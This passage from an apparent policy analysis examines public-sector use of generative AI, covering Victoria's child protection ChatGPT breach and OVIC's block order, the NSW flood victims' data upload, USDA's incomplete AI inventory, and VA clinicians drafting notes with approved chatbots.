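The worker's colleagues had known about the ChatGPT use for three or four months, possibly longer, but it became a formal matter only after the lawyer read the report.

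The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. It found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, in documents such as court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The signs were mostly stylistic. For example, one description of a family home mentioned "trash cans" and a "musty odor", with the American spelling of "odour".

The figure of 100 is only a rough guide. The unit had wider problems with work quality, so reviewers often could not tell a chatbot's text from a colleague's poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed about the same document. Careful editing would also have removed most of the signs they looked for. OVIC read nine sample documents and agreed with the department that none had played down risk as badly as the court report.

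Across the whole department, web logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, opened the ChatGPT website on department devices between July and December 2023. The logs did not record what anyone typed, and they counted a single visit the same as daily use. The department had not banned the site, so visiting it was not misconduct.

In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed all of these employees to ask how they were using AI. Ten replied, with examples such as translation and writing a macro for Outlook. OVIC concluded that the department did not know how its staff used ChatGPT or whether that use was appropriate.

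### Why general policies were not "reasonable steps"

Public bodies in Victoria must follow the Information Privacy Principles under the Privacy and Data Protection Act 2014. OVIC found that the department had breached two of them. Principle 3.1 requires organizations to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they collect, use or disclose is accurate, complete and up to date. Principle 4.1 requires them to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold from misuse, loss and unauthorized access, modification or disclosure.

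The accuracy principle extends to what a chatbot writes, because OVIC treats generated text about a person as a new collection of personal information. The department therefore had to take reasonable steps to prevent errors like the one about the doll, whether or not the worker had entered any names. What the worker entered was disputed, but it mattered only for the second breach, the disclosure to OpenAI.

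Because both principles require only reasonable steps, an error or a leak does not by itself put a department in breach. The department argued that it had controls in place, including an acceptable-use policy for technology, online courses on privacy and security, and a code of conduct. In May 2023 it had also held three sessions for managers that touched on the risks of generative AI. It pointed out that the worker had broken several provisions of the acceptable-use policy.

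OVIC weighed these controls against the sensitivity of the information, the harm that could follow, and how foreseeable the risks were. It found that none of them dealt specifically with ordinary staff using generative AI. The department had not trained staff in how the tools work, set rules on when to use them, or restricted access. The regulator thought staff could not be expected to work out from general policies whether and how to use something so new, and that briefing managers and hoping they would pass the message on was not an effective substitute.

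The department's argument has some merit. The worker claimed to have removed names, so they presumably knew that names did not belong in ChatGPT, and another general reminder about confidentiality might have changed little. But the worker seems to have missed that other details of a case can identify a family, and that a chatbot can produce confident text that is wrong. Training on chatbots could have covered both.

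The department issued specific guidance on generative AI on October 25, 2023, some weeks after the worker drafted the report. It instructed staff not to enter any client or case information into public tools and to avoid using them for child protection queries. OVIC considered the content "broadly fit for purpose" but thought the department had weakened it by also asking staff to assess the benefits and risks themselves.

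A bigger problem was that the department could not check whether staff followed the guidance. OVIC decided that the risks in child protection were "too great to be managed by policy and guidance alone", and it did not have to prove that staff were ignoring the guidance.

### Fifteen blocked websites and one enterprise product

The regulator can issue a compliance notice, which is a binding order, when a breach is serious, repeated or flagrant. Deputy commissioner Rachel Dixon found these breaches serious and signed a notice on September 3, 2024. It applied only to the department's child protection staff.

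Under the notice, the department had to direct these staff by September 24 not to use web-based generative AI text tools for official work. By November 5, 2024, it had to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly, and keep them blocked until November 5, 2026. AI features inside common search engines were exempt. The department also had to scan regularly for similar new tools so that it could block those too. From March 2025, it had to report to OVIC every six months on how well the measures worked. Failing to comply with such a notice is a criminal offense.

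The department had been able to block websites all along, but OVIC found no evidence that it had blocked any AI tool.

The notice also required the department to prevent child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an enterprise product. A good contract can stop a supplier from training on case files, but it can't ensure that a summary of a case file is accurate. In her reply, the department's secretary, Peta McCannon, acknowledged a significant risk to data quality when staff do not check AI output properly, even if the AI is "secure and sanctioned". On this reasoning, replacing the worker's consumer account with an enterprise account would have fixed the disclosure but not what the report said about the doll.

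McCannon accepted both breaches and promised to carry out the required actions. But she called the case "an isolated incident" and wrote that the regulator had not found any staff using AI to generate content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found such use, since the worker had used ChatGPT for a report to the Children's Court. The 100 cases with signs of ChatGPT also make "isolated" hard to accept, though that evidence is weak. Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records that Georgie Crozier questioned the Minister for Children about the ban in the state's upper house the following month.

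The department could apply to change the notice if the technology or its own safeguards improved, provided it gave strong evidence. The blocks had to stay in place until November 5, 2026, unless OVIC agreed to end them sooner. The notice doesn't require them after that date, but the two privacy principles still apply, so the department would risk a second finding if it lifted the blocks without putting other effective controls in place.

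### Flood victims' records in New South Wales

The NSW Reconstruction Authority runs the Resilient Homes Program in the north of the state, which flooded badly in 2022. The government offers to buy flood-prone homes, help pay for rebuilding, or make houses more resilient, for example by raising them, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*.

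Between March 12 and 15, 2025, someone working for the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' data to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. In its first public notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the authority estimated that the breach might affect up to 3,000 people. After forensic analysis, it put the number at 2,031 in an updated page, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

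The data included names, contact details, home addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information, along with some comments on people's finances. It did not include bank details or driver's license, passport, Medicare or tax file numbers. The authority had found no evidence that any of it was public or that a third party had accessed it. The authority has not publicly explained what the worker wanted ChatGPT to do with the spreadsheet.

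Butcher (2026) covered a February 2026 parliamentary budget hearing in *New details emerge on RA data breach*, for the local news site The Lismore App. Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, testified there that the worker had downloaded the file from one of the program's Salesforce systems and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, in breach of the state government's IT policies.

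The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, much as alerts reportedly did at the US cybersecurity agency CISA. But the authority needed the file itself to find out whose data the worker had uploaded, and it had to ask the worker for it. According to Clarke, the worker did not hand over the correct files at first, and the authority had to make several requests. If the system had kept a copy of what it flagged, the authority would not have had to rely on the person under investigation.

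Janelle Saffin, the minister responsible for the authority, told the hearing that she was formally notified of the breach on July 7, nearly four months after the upload. The authority disclosed it to the public on October 6, a public holiday, almost seven months after the upload. Saffin said it took that long to work out which files were involved, and she conceded that the delay "wasn't satisfactory". Published accounts do not give the date the monitoring system detected the file, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before the authority knew.

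Janelle Saffin ordered an expert review, which she announced in *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025). The NSW Reconstruction Authority has since published a short summary of the findings. The reviewers identified weaknesses in governance, training and data security. They called for more practical policies, clearer decision-making and more regular checks of security controls.

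In response, the authority adopted its own data breach policy, added guidance on AI to its privacy plan, expanded mandatory training and committed to a dedicated privacy function. It also reports that it now blocks uploads of personal information to AI tools and limits manual downloads from core systems such as SmartyGrants.

The limit on downloads may be the most useful of these changes. Someone who can't export 12,000 rows can't upload them to any chatbot, including a new one that isn't blocked yet or one used on a private laptop.

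### Did it matter that the worker was a contractor?

The NSW Reconstruction Authority has not described the worker's status consistently. It used "former contractor" in its first notice, and Clarke also used "contractor" at the hearing. The authority used "former temporary staff member" on its updated page and "former temporary employee" in a March 26, 2026 entry in its public register of data breaches. A contractor works under a contract for services, often through another company, while a temporary employee works under the same kind of staff rules as the child protection worker in Victoria.

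If the worker was a contractor, their contract could have assigned responsibility for the data. The authority's statements do not describe the contract's terms, so it is not publicly known whether they restricted the use of AI or required confidentiality. At the hearing, Clarke cited the government's IT policies.

A contract could have banned unapproved AI tools, required the contractor to hand over files promptly after an incident, and made the contractor pay some of the costs. The US General Services Administration considered regulating contractors' own use of AI in this way, then mostly dropped the idea. Such terms would have been most useful during the months when the authority was trying to obtain the right file, because it could have demanded the file under the contract. The authority could also have claimed the cost of the forensic work, though a claim against one temporary worker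 may not be worth much.

Procurement rules would probably not have prevented the upload. The IT policies already prohibited it, so a second written prohibition might have made little difference. The worker had access to the data, permission to export it and a browser that could reach ChatGPT. The child protection worker, an employee, was in much the same position, with access to case files and no block on the website. The two agencies afterwards changed mainly this access, under orders in Victoria and after a review in New South Wales.

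A contract with the worker also gives an agency no rights against OpenAI when the worker uses a personal account.

### What privacy law did that procurement could not

Privacy law makes an agency responsible for the personal data it holds, whether or not a purchase is involved. In Victoria, this allowed an outside regulator to examine the department's policies and web logs, reject its defense, and order it to block the tools. Procurement rules would not have prompted such an examination, because nobody had proposed to buy ChatGPT.

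In New South Wales, the law helped mainly by requiring disclosure. Under the state's mandatory notification scheme, agencies must inform the Privacy Commissioner about serious data breaches and take steps to notify the people affected. The commissioner confirmed in IPC NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025) that the authority had reported this breach. The authority also contacted the people affected and arranged identity support. Notification came late, but purchasing rules would not have required it at all. A contract clause on incident reports, like the one in the GovAI Coalition's template, requires a supplier to inform the government but does not require anyone to inform the flood victims whose data was exposed.

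The law was much less effective at preventing the damage. Both states had privacy duties in force when the workers used ChatGPT, but these duties didn't stop either worker. Regulators didn't discover either case. A lawyer found the first by reading closely, and a monitoring system detected the second.

Privacy law did not get the data back either. In its register entry, a year after the upload, the NSW Reconstruction Authority listed the duration of the exposure as "Ongoing". In Victoria, OVIC considered that only OpenAI controlled any further use of the family's information. Procurement has an advantage here, because an agency with an enterprise account can include a deletion requirement in the contract.

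### Federal agencies turn to training and registers

The two state cases did not bind Australia's federal agencies, which now follow version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government. The agencies publish statements about their use of AI, and a website called the APS AI Tracker archives these statements and uses AI models to summarize changes to them. The statements may omit some of what the agencies' internal rules contain.

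Until June 2026, the federal media regulator's statement barred staff from using generative AI tools without specific approval and prior training. According to APS AI Tracker's *Australian Communications and Media Authority*, version 2.0 of the statement replaced this rule with mandatory AI training for all staff and a risk assessment before approval. Tools still need approval, so the relaxation is limited. The main difference is that training now reaches employees who, like the child protection worker in Victoria, never ask for a tool.

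The Department of Social Services has named more of the tools its staff use. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* lists a government service called GovAI Multi-Model, two versions of Microsoft Copilot and the transcription tool Otter AI. The department also made AI training mandatory and planned a register of its AI uses. But its January 2026 statement marked most of the policy's requirements as still in development, with deadlines as late as December 2026.

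The Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces workplace law, already keeps such a register, as APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* shows. Like the American use case inventories, it can list only the uses the agency knows about.

AI training and a list of named tools would count for more than a general acceptable-use policy under the standard OVIC applied in Victoria. They might still not be enough for records as sensitive as a child protection file, where OVIC insisted on a block. The Department of Social Services also promises that a person will check every AI output before anyone acts on it, but the Victorian court report had passed a similar check when the team manager signed it.

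## The incomplete AI inventory at the US Department of Agriculture

US federal agencies have kept registers of their AI uses, like the Fair Work Ombudsman's, since a December 2020 executive order required them. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The registers, called use case inventories, can include free tools. FedScoop reported that they listed 2,133 uses across the civilian agencies for 2024.

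The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) checked one of these inventories. USDA uses AI to estimate corn and soybean yields, identify supply-chain risks and make recommendations on permits, according to Government Executive's *USDA is using AI, but doesn’t have the required controls*. The inspectors could not verify that the inventory was complete or accurate, according to USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published on May 12, 2026. Most of the AI listed had started running without an authorization to operate (ATO).

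### What the inspectors checked

The inspection covered the whole department and all 82 operational AI uses in its 2024 inventory. The inspectors worked remotely from July 2025 to March 2026 and used the 2024 inventory because USDA did not publish the next one until January 2026. They interviewed officials in the chief information officer's office, read the department's policies, and searched the department's tracking database for each use's security paperwork.

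They found that 73 of the 82 uses had no ATO before they went into operation and did not appear in the database. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, leaving seven with their authorizations in order. A 2014 departmental regulation requires an ATO for every IT system, including cloud services and contractor-provided systems. As at 18F, the rule clearly applied, but staff did not follow it.

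The figure of 73 may include uses of AI inside larger systems that already had an ATO, because an ATO covers a system, while a use case is a purpose that AI serves within one. The published figures do not separate these cases from tools that nobody had reviewed. However, USDA agreed with the finding and did not dispute the count.

The inspectors also used their judgment to choose eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, for example because they could affect people's privacy or access to government services. The chief information officer's office had not performed or documented the required reviews of these eight. This selection can't show how common the failure was across all 82 uses. The finding does conflict with *USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025), in which the department's chief AI officer wrote that he did this review for every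 use in the inventory, though he may have done so without keeping records.

Finally, the inspectors compared the department's progress with seven requirements of M-25-21, the White House memorandum on using AI.

| Requirement | Deadline | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Develop a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
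| Update agency policies | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Develop a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Publish a use case inventory | Every year | Yes |
| Put minimum safeguards on high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

USDA met the four requirements that called for an appointment or a published document, but missed the three that would have governed how staff use AI. The "yes" for the inventory means only that USDA published one. The inspectors finished their fieldwork just before the April deadline for the safeguards, but they discussed the results with officials on April 23, and the department's reply promised an impact assessment template only by September.

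USDA had missed the deadline for a new generative AI policy, but it had a strict interim one from October 2023. Government Executive's report that the department had no such policy at all is therefore too strong. *Interim Guidance on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence at USDA* (Washington, 2023) prohibited employees and contractors from using public generative AI tools for official work. The ban applied whether or not the department had blocked the website, and it covered any equipment used for official duties, including private phones. Staff who wanted an exception had to apply to a review board. According to Alvares, the board had considered more than 30 proposals by October 2025 and let over two dozen proceed to an exploration phase.

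### Staff would have had to report themselves

USDA compiles its inventory through a "data call", a request for information that the chief AI officer sends around the department. Alvares wrote that he sends it twice a year, while the inspectors described it as annual and dated the latest one to September 2, 2025. The request goes to assistant chief data officers, who contact the people working on AI in their part of the department. This method suits a team that has built a model to forecast crop yields, but the officers have no reason to contact an employee who summarizes letters with a free chatbot, because she isn't "working on AI" in that sense.

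Even if the request reached her, she would have to admit to a use the 2023 memo forbade, on a form that asks for a contact email address. More frequent requests would catch new projects sooner but would not change her incentives.

The inspectors warned that relying on self-reporting "can create a false sense of security" and contribute to shadow AI, but they did not report finding any. They started from the uses that staff had declared, and their stated methods did not include searching web logs or purchase-card statements, or surveying employees. Their evidence therefore shows weak control of the AI that the department knew about, and a risk that there was more. Undeclared use could involve a handful of people or a large share of the workforce. Even a crude check would have narrowed that range, as web logs did for the child protection department in Victoria.

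The inspectors also gave inconsistent definitions of the shadow AI they were warning against. One definition in their report covers only unsanctioned use of a "Departmental AI tool", which would leave out a personal ChatGPT account, while another covers any AI tool.

They attributed shadow AI mainly to poor inventory controls. A poor inventory helps to hide unapproved use, but it is unlikely to be why people start. *Artificial Intelligence at USDA and PPQ*, a 2025 presentation by Babbitt, an employee of the department's plant quarantine program, suggests a likelier cause. Staff then had no approved way to use a large language model except by joining a test of Microsoft's Copilot, and the department blocked the major AI websites, including their technical documentation. Babbitt's program relied heavily on outside researchers and vendors to try out generative AI on their own networks. She did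 not report any unapproved use, but employees in this position have an obvious motive for it.

The 2023 memo required the senior IT officer in each part of the department to "proactively search for unauthorized use" of generative AI, which could have uncovered such use. Neither the inspection report nor the compliance plan gives results from any such search. The department probably had some of the data it needed, since Babbitt reminds staff in a summary of the acceptable-use guidelines that departmental systems are continually monitored. Comparing a month of web traffic with the inventory would show which AI sites staff had opened from the office without declaring a use, though it would miss use on private phones.

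### One use case, thousands of users

Even an honest and complete inventory would reveal little about how many employees use chatbots. Each entry represents a purpose, which OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) calls a "specific scenario". A soybean forecast that three analysts run is one use case, and so is a chatbot that 10,000 people use to draft emails. If the agency lists drafting, summarizing and coding separately, the same chatbot counts as three use cases.

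The rules for the following year made everyday chatbot use even less visible. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses that an agency may report once for the whole organization, unless a use is high-impact. They include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, transcribing meetings and generating code, which covers most of what office workers do with a chatbot. OMB explained that it would be impracticable to report every use of commercial products individually. This is reasonable, because thousands of near-identical entries about email would make it hard to find the few that affect somebody's benefits.

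The US International Trade Commission, a small agency, filled in a form that listed common uses of AI. For each use, it answered yes or no, named the product, and estimated the number of users within a range. For first drafts, it entered Microsoft 365 Copilot and "1-100". OSHRC, the small commission that hears workplace safety disputes, answered no for first drafts in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), though the form gives ChatGPT and Gemini as sample products. If an employee there used a personal ChatGPT account for first drafts, the answer would still be no unless she told someone.

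USDA publishes its common uses in a separate file about a page long (2.4 kilobytes). The department's chatbot use may soon grow a great deal. In 2026 it told Fast Company that it was "proud" to sponsor xAI's chatbot Grok for federal approval and planned to use it for a range of applications. Even if thousands of employees used Grok to draft and summarize, the public inventory might not gain an entry.

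The inventories are no better at identifying free tools. For 2024, OMB asked whether a use relied solely on "commercial-off-the-shelf or freely available AI products", so a paid license and a free account got the same answer. On the 2025 form, agencies instead report whether they bought the system from a vendor, had it developed under contract, or developed it in-house. None of these options describes a free chatbot that an official signed up for.

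### GAO's count includes plans

The most widely quoted figures on generative AI in the US government come from these inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) examined 11 agencies, not including USDA. Those agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023, 32 of them generative, and 1,110 in 2024, 282 of them generative.

Many of the 282 entries were plans, although GAO presented them as rapidly escalating use. For 84, an agency had only stated a need and written down its requirements, and another 75 were still in acquisition or development. The remaining 123, or 44%, were in testing or operation, or had already ended.

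Definitions also affect the totals. The counts for the Department of Energy and NASA fell after new guidance clarified which research projects to leave out. NASA had reported generative AI in 2023 but listed none for 2024. Yet it told GAO that it had guidelines on appropriate use of generative AI and trained staff to protect federal information while using it, so the count of zero does not show that nobody at NASA used a chatbot. GAO judged the inventories reliable enough for a general overview of what agencies reported. They are good evidence that agencies were starting many more generative AI projects, but they give little indication of how many civil servants had adopted it themselves.

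Other agencies also had problems with their AI inventories. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO had recommended that 15 correct or complete theirs. In May 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published an inventory.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) studied 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, through 44 contracts and other agreements. It counted something as an acquisition only if the agency used a contract to pay for it. That rule is sensible for a study of purchasing, but it excludes consumer accounts.

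GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not required. GAO noted that agencies get new features faster this way but may have no contract terms that address AI. One of the 13 acquisitions was missing from the public inventory, and GAO learned of it only because the agency's leaders suggested it. The project was recent, so the inventory may have been out of date.

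GAO's main criticism was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases, such as which data-rights clauses or testing requirements had worked. All four agreed to start. This should improve future contracts, but it won't affect staff who adopt AI without waiting for a contract. Senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs, one of the four, told GAO that awarding an ordinary contract can take two years.

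### A purchasing checklist for an inventory problem

USDA's inspectors recommended a process to review and update the inventory continually. The department replied that it would add an AI checklist to all IT procurements. Before a purchase goes ahead, the checklist must show that the AI use is in the inventory and that somebody has decided whether it is high-impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate can then approve or deny the purchase.

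For AI that the department buys, this improves on the data call, because a team that wants its software has a reason to complete the entry. It does nothing about tools that nobody procures. For example, Babbitt's colleagues could use a free, limited version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot inside a code editor they already had. In her presentation, she reported "rapid adoption" of vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The checklist would not have applied because nothing was purchased.

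The inspectors accepted the checklist anyway. To close the recommendation, USDA has to submit a copy of the checklist it has developed and implemented, but it doesn't have to show that the inventory has become more complete.

USDA also promised to check for added AI in systems that already have an ATO, as well as in new systems that need one. If reviewers find any, the chief AI officer and the chief information security officer will reconsider the ATO and analyze the effects. This review could catch a chatbot that a vendor adds to maintenance software. It might also catch the free coding assistant, if the editor is part of an authorized system. Alvares had already announced in 2025 that the department would look for AI in authorized systems during the coming fiscal year.

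But a review of authorized systems starts from USDA's security database, which was missing most of the AI that the department knew about. The checklist covers what USDA buys, and the review covers what it has authorized. A public chatbot that an employee opens in a browser is not a departmental system, so consumer accounts remain subject only to the 2023 controls: the ban, the website blocks and the searches that local IT officers were supposed to make.

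By early December 2026, two of the department's four target dates had passed. The checklist was due on June 30, and USDA does not appear to have published it or announced that it is in use, though it could exist as an internal form. The public inventory, which USDA now calls the *Super Intelligence Inventory*, does not appear to be continually updated. On November 4, it still contained only files from January, although OMB had told agencies to update their inventories as appropriate to reflect the April deadline for high-impact AI.

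The impact assessment template and a department-wide regulation requiring its use were due on September 30. In August, USDA's *Directives by Category* listed no regulation on AI, and it is not publicly known whether USDA issued one by the deadline. The list included a new regulation on managing cybersecurity risk, dated June 23, which apparently replaces the 2014 rule on ATOs. The policy updates and the review of authorized systems are due on December 31. Departmental rules give USDA until May 2027, a year after the inspectors' acceptance, to complete all four actions. The AI regulation has been delayed before. Alvares expected to publish a draft in fall 2025, and Babbitt's slides gave December of that year.

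## Clinical use of approved chatbots at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), inspectors examined two chatbots that the department had approved for patient data and supplied to all its staff. A clinician who drafted a medical note with one of them was using an official tool, unlike the undeclared AI that worried USDA's inspectors. But VA had not applied the safeguards it requires for high-impact AI, and it had no system for tracking the chatbots' mistakes.

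The two chatbots are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The clinicians work for the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that runs its hospitals and serves about 9 million enrolled veterans.

### What the inspector general examined

VA's inspector general began a national review in October 2025. On January 15, before finishing it, the office published a warning memorandum, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The inspectors had learned from interviews that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. They had also learned that the officials who introduced the chatbots for clinical use had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, the VHA office that helps oversee patient safety programs. The memorandum made no recommendations.

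The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed on June 11. The inspectors had worked until early February, with a break of more than three weeks during a government shutdown. They interviewed leaders in VHA and VA's IT office, read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, reviewed an internal collection of prompts, and searched VA's patient safety reports. Their stated methods do not include interviewing ordinary clinicians or comparing medical notes with what happened at the visit, so the review is much better evidence of how VA governed the chatbots than of how the chatbots affected patients.

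### How many clinicians used the chatbots, and for what

The inspectors could not say how many clinicians used the chatbots, because VA had no means of measuring clinical use. As a rough sign of interest, they counted active users of two AI discussion sites on Microsoft Teams over 90 days and found 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) traces that figure to adding the two counts together. The sum isn't a count of clinical users, because someone can follow a discussion about AI without using it in patient care, and the same person may be active on both sites.

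The Department of Veterans Affairs' AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), reports that more than 100,000 employees had joined VA GPT by October 2025. The department's 2025 inventory lists over 95,000, according to MeriTalk. Both totals cover all kinds of employees, including those who process benefit claims or manage budgets.

Clinicians give the chatbot clinical information, such as a transcript of a visit, and instruct it to turn this into a note. They can then copy the note into the patient's electronic health record. Two VHA employees had created an app where colleagues could share their instructions. The inspectors found 135 instructions there and classed 79 as clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarizing care and six for other purposes.

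The inspectors treated the 135 prompts as a sample of all the prompts VA staff had written. The sample is probably unrepresentative, because people who share prompts tend to be enthusiasts. A shared prompt might also have hundreds of regular users or none. The collection does show that staff were using the chatbots for much more than office work, and that the most common clinical task among the people who shared prompts was drafting notes.

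### No new purchase, so no new assessment

MeriTalk reports that VA's inventory describes VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks. Staff training also presented the chatbots mainly as office software. The examples in VA Library Network's *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering* (2025) include drafting a performance review, planning a project and writing a memo to justify a contract.

To help it notice new AI, VA directs staff to the AI inventory at several stages of buying and developing technology, including the chief information officer's review of a purchase and the authorization to operate (ATO), according to its strategy. These stages suit products acquired for a specific purpose. But a clinician who pastes a visit transcript into a chatbot she already has is not buying or building anything, so she reaches none of them, and neither does a colleague who borrows her prompt. The possible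 harm has grown from a clumsy email to an omitted drug allergy, but nothing has happened that would prompt VA to reassess the risk.

The chatbots also gained features after their release. In September 2025, VA GPT began accepting up to 20 PDF files at a time, which makes it much easier to summarize a long medical history. VHA has since enabled web search in Copilot Chat. Staff did not have to acquire a new product to get either feature.

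VA had authorized both chatbots for use with patient health information. Its AI teams regularly gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for using VA GPT to write clinical documentation. Clinicians had therefore not clearly exceeded what VA permitted, although their use went beyond the risks it had assessed. Guidance on appropriate clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft when the inspectors cited it. One of VA's AI leaders told them that the two chatbots "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

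Responsibility for the chatbots was also loosely organized. VHA's National AI Institute, which had three employees, and the chief AI officer's small staff in the IT office worked together informally. The patient safety center's AI lead described to the inspectors one meeting on AI with VHA's Digital Health Office and other attempts at contact that did not lead to a joint working group.

VA's AI leaders said they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". For a chatbot, that level is the individual clinician, who can correct her own draft but can't see whether the same mistake keeps appearing at other hospitals. M-25-21, the White House memorandum on using AI, supported the leader's view by directing agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation, but it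 also requires them to manage risks in proportion to the expected harm.

### Were the chatbots high-impact AI?

VA did not label either chatbot high-impact, a designation that depends on whether AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision. It therefore did not have to test them before clinical use, assess their impact or monitor their performance.

VA's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the answers. After the January memorandum, a VA official made a similar argument in Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), saying that clinicians use AI only as a support tool and that staff always make the decisions about care.

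This reasonably describes a doctor who corrects a draft minutes after seeing the patient, but it is less convincing for a doctor who relies on a summary of a long record she hasn't read. Another clinician may also later base treatment on a note without knowing that a chatbot drafted it.

The inspectors called the comparison with search engines flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot produces new text. A more basic problem was that neither chatbot could search the web at the time, and VA GPT's information stopped at October 2023, according to the training slides.

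VA did label as high-impact another tool it was piloting, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the note. Most of the clinical prompts in the shared collection did much the same job. This further undermines VA's position, because if a clinician's review of the draft were enough to avoid the label, the scribe would have avoided it too.

VA labeled 215 of the 367 uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact, Nextgov/FCW reported, so it was not reluctant to use the label in general. The inventory also had a category for uses that an agency had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. VA listed nothing in that category, where it could have recorded a considered decision that clinical use of the chatbots was not high-impact.

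VA could have listed clinical note drafting as a separate use and labeled only that use high-impact. Labeling all of Copilot Chat high-impact would have been a poor solution, because most office work with it doesn't meet the definition. The inspectors made the same distinction for their own work. They used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, checked its output against the originals, and explained that their use was not high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for any decision.

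### Why the scribe had more oversight

The scribe went through a long purchasing process. In 2023 VA opened a competition with one track for software that drafts notes from clinical visits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*. In its 2024 inventory, the department classed the scribe as "rights- and safety-impacting", the older equivalent of "high-impact". In June 2025 it awarded one of the winners, Abridge, a pilot contract worth up to $5.37 million, according to OrangeSlices AI's *VA Digital Health Office inks contract for AI-enabled COTS Scribe Solution*. A second company, Knowtex, also took part. The pilot began that October at 10 medical centers, with plans to expand to more than 130, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Rise8, Thoughtworks Secure VA Contract to Support Ambient Scribe AI Rollout*.

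The scribe's defined purpose explains much of the difference. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Ambient Scribe Enterprise IDIQ*, a notice for a later and larger purchase, defines the scope of work as transcribing clinical encounters and generating notes. From that description, a reviewer can tell that the product will affect medical records and work out what to test. Someone reviewing a general-purpose chatbot first has to guess how thousands of employees will use it.

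Other differences probably mattered too. The scribe records a private conversation, so VA planned to use it only with patients who opted in. Asking patients for permission makes a tool hard to introduce quietly. VA also started the scribe in a few hospitals, whereas it offered the chatbots to everyone. A small pilot makes it practical to question users and compare results. GovCIO's *VA Focuses on High-Impact Use Cases in AI Strategy Update* reports that Evan Carey, the acting head of the National AI Institute, told Congress that VA was evaluating how well the scribe performed, whether users accepted it and what veterans thought of it.

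The supplier also had a reason to help, since it wanted a larger contract. In *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026), a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, Abridge's representative said that clinicians could flag problems in a note and that a national VA team audited a sample for quality. This is a vendor's account, but it describes the kind of feedback that the inspectors found missing for the chatbots.

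The scribe's intended use probably mattered more than the fact that VA bought it. VA had classed the scribe as high-risk before it signed the Abridge contract, and the rules for high-risk uses of AI require the same safeguards whether an agency buys the tool or builds it. Buying it still helped, because a competition, a contract and a list of pilot sites gave officials several occasions to carry out those safeguards. One scribe program and two chatbots are too few to measure how much each factor contributed.

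AI scribes were inaccurate despite the greater oversight. A VHA study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* compared notes by 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 clinicians on the same five simulated visits. The AI notes scored lower, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026). Scribes had particular trouble with background noise and with clinicians who wore masks, according to The Hospitalist. VA still plans to expand its program gradually under an enterprise contract (Robles, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, 2026), but it can now use this evidence to warn clinicians that a scribe's draft needs careful editing.

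### No reported harm, and little chance of finding any

The inspectors had no similar results for notes that clinicians drafted with VA GPT or Copilot Chat. They relied on an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5%. Of those hallucinations, 44% were rated major, meaning that they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the clinically relevant sentences, and 17% of these omissions were rated major. The study shows that AI can introduce serious errors into clinical notes, but its error rates may not apply to VA, where staff used different tools and wrote their own prompts.

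The inspectors then looked for evidence of harm. VHA records medical errors and near misses in a system it shares with the Defense Department's health agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. They also described no case in which a chatbot's mistake had injured a patient.

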